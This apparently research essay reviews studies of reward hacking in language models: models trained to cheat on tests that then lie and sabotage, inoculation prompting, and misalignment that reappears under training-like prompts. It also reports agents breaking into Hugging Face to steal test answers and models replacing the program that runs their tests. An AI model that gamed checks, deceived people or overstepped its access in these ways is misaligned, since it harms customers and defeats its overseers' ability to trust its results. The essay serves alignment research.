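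Both models did become misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a set of tricks instead of a character. They also suspect that reading documents about reward hacking beforehand may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait and associate that trait with villains. But Anthropic found the effect without such documents too, so the documents can't be essential.

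A smaller model gave a similar result. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, raised gpt-oss-20b's rate of cheating on one set of programming tasks from 3% to 38%. Its harmful actions in staged workplace tests rose only slightly, and the most extreme kinds of misalignment stayed near zero. One model first trained to follow a set of written rules lied more after learning to cheat. But in a control, ordinary training on fixing bugs increased lying too, so the increase can't be attributed specifically to the cheating.

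The published record may also make the effect look more reliable than it is. According to a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, several people had tried and failed to produce it with reinforcement learning before Anthropic did, and they published nothing. That is one person's recollection, but failed experiments often go unpublished.

Learning to cheat harmlessly can make a model worse in other ways, but often it doesn't. The studies that found this effect share a weakness, since the misconduct took place in invented companies and in answers to odd questions. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned model it was being tested reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave well, but they tested only two models and have little confidence in the result.

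### When the prompt allows the shortcut

Anthropic's researchers repeated their training, changing only the prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated over 99% of the time, but its wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this inoculation prompting because, like a vaccine, it exposes the model to the bad behaviour in a form meant to prevent wider misalignment.

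The most interesting result for the question of harmless wrongs is that whether the model later lied and sabotaged depended largely on what it had been told about the shortcut. That was the only difference between the cases, since the model did the same thing to the same tests and caused no damage in either. The control with requested insecure code showed the same pattern. The code was just as dangerous when the user had asked for it, but the model's later conduct differed.

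Jose and Stastny replicated this. Models given permission to cheat still learned to do so, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, prompts that asked for the bad trait cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, more than placebo prompts did. The main exception is AISI's replication, in which Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts with one model. On two tests, the models with inoculation prompts showed the most misconduct.

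Permission can also reduce the cheating itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on code that passed one visible test and failed everything else. When the training prompts asked for exactly that kind of code, the model later wrote correct solutions to ordinary requests more often. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use the programming language C#, worked much worse, so the improvement didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

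A simple calculation suggests why permission might matter. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that an assistant is a cheat. An honest assistant would write the fake palindrome function unasked 1% of the time, and a cheat would do so 50% of the time. Seeing this once should raise your estimate to about 34%. But if the user asked for a fake and either kind of assistant would have obliged, your estimate should stay at 1%.

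Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it may work similarly. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model changes less when its prompt makes the training answer less surprising. A model trained to cheat without being asked may become a character who cheats, and it was trained on a great deal of human writing in which such characters do other bad things. If the prompt asks for the cheating, an ordinary helpful assistant would do it, so the model's character doesn't have to change.

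### How far this supports judging by rules

One could take these results as support for the rights-based view. The napper in Ripstein's example does nothing wrong if the owner has agreed. Similarly, a model seems to learn nothing bad from a shortcut that the developer has allowed. On this reading, a model that takes a shortcut without permission learns to break rules.

Tan and colleagues' other results don't fit this reading. They trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This breaks no rule and wrongs nobody, yet it also produced some emergent misalignment, so the spread doesn't require rule-breaking. They could largely prevent the spread by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompt, which also worked for insecure code and reward hacking. That sentence only makes bad behaviour less surprising and doesn't permit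 it, so permission isn't necessary to stop the spread.

If breaking a rule is what makes later conduct worse, models that cheat after being told not to should become more misaligned than models that were never forbidden to. Anthropic found that models told not to cheat took longer to learn how, but were more misaligned once they did. Jose, who trained models on written examples, couldn't reproduce this result. Yudelson and Ivanov couldn't either, even with a prompt that called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". Their model briefly stopped cheating and then resumed, its misconduct scores barely moved, and in the transcripts they read it never mentioned the prohibition. It may have learned to ignore that part of the prompt, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about a model that understands a rule and breaks it.

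Jose and Stastny tested whether a model's general opinion of cheating has the same effect as permission. Before reinforcement learning, they trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The models came to speak well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without this preparation. Jose and Stastny conclude that the new belief was shallow. That is plausible, but it is a problem for developers, because a model can say that an act is allowed and still generalise from it as if it were wrong.

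The results therefore seem to mostly reflect how models are trained. Models learn from people's writing, and people associate cheating with bad character. If a model makes the same association, that is evidence of what people believe about rule-breaking, but not of whether they are right. If models had learned from writing in which only honest characters cheated at tests, cheating in training might not lead to worse conduct, but we wouldn't conclude from this that cheating was innocent.

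The results do give harm theorists a reason to pay attention to rules, even if breaking a rule isn't wrong in itself. Two models may write the same fake function and do the same amount of damage, but if only one was asked for a fake, the other is more worrying. Anyone who records misbehaviour to predict harm should therefore record whether the model had permission.

Anthropic can allow a model to cheat on Anthropic's own tests, but that permission doesn't cover giving a customer a function that only appears to work. If a model learns to cheat under a prompt that allows it and keeps cheating after release, its customers have as much reason to complain as if it had learned to cheat without permission, even if it never sabotages anything.

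### Whether permission removes the problem or hides it

Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained to write insecure code on request, which had seemed fine. They asked GPT-4.1 versions the usual questions but worded them like the training prompts, adding that the user was preparing materials for a class and had a legitimate purpose. The share of misaligned answers rose from almost zero to 7.1%. Asked about gender roles, for example, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. With the same wording, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o models trained on requested insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

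Inoculation prompts had a similar weakness. In one experiment, the training prompt told models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When given that prompt again after training, models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if they had written their own. Reinforcement learning is more like the second case, so Anthropic's method may be safer than the early experiments on imitation suggest. But some of the misconduct that permission seems to remove may return when a model sees a prompt like the one used in training.

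In *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) also warn that if training and test prompts differ, a model may show everything it learned, good and bad, only when given the training prompt. Researchers can then mistake the absence of a bad trait in testing for a cure. Riché and Warncke found that rewording the prompt from example to example reduced this problem, but the bad trait then came back more often.

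Permission also works only if the prompt describes the behaviour well enough. Jose found that a simple request to reward hack had little effect when the cheating was more realistic, with code that looked right at first glance and hid the expected answers in its error handling. A long prompt based on the one he had used to create the examples did work. A developer who doesn't yet know how its model will cheat can't write such a prompt.

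### Cheating by models in use

These experiments show what can happen when a model learns to cheat in training, but they don't show that a released model that cheats often is more likely to commit sabotage. A model doesn't normally change while people are using it, so cheating in a customer's project can't make the model worse unless the developer later trains on a record of that cheating. Otherwise, the cheating could at most be a sign of a problem the model already had.

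A direct test would measure cheating and more serious misconduct in the same group of released models, but nobody seems to have published one. It would be hard to do well. If researchers compared ten models and found a correlation of 0.5 between the two rates, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86, which is consistent with no relationship or a very strong one. Copies and close relatives of a model would add less information than unrelated models. More careful training might also reduce both kinds of misconduct, so the rates could be correlated even if neither affected the other. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling cheating rates from different tests, because the rates depend on what each test let the model exploit.

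A model that cheats often at one kind of task doesn't always cheat often at others. Khursheed and colleagues' rule-trained models learned to cheat at programming, but on the low-stakes tasks from *School of Reward Hacks* they cheated about half as often as a model without the rules. Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated much more at software tasks than at others, and often missed easy opportunities to cheat in unfamiliar settings. In a note quoted under the same post, OpenAI researchers describe a model that seemed interested in reward but showed no sign of a villainous character on two of Anthropic's tests. But it rarely succeeded at cheating in training, so it isn't a good test of how successful cheating affects a model.

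Harmless cheating can also predict harm more directly, because the same behaviour can do damage in a different setting even if the model hasn't become wicked. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, so their cheating had a victim. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training which rewards cheating could be one factor behind such incidents, though they didn't test this. A harmless event is a good warning only if the harmful one would have the same cause, as with Heinrich's ratio of small accidents to large ones.

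Some harmless cheating is much more worrying than the rest. Padding a thank-you note with the word "grateful" reveals little about what a model would do with access to a company's servers. But a model that replaces the program running its tests has shown that it will tamper with the system around it to get a better score, and on a customer's machine the same habit could disable something that people rely on.
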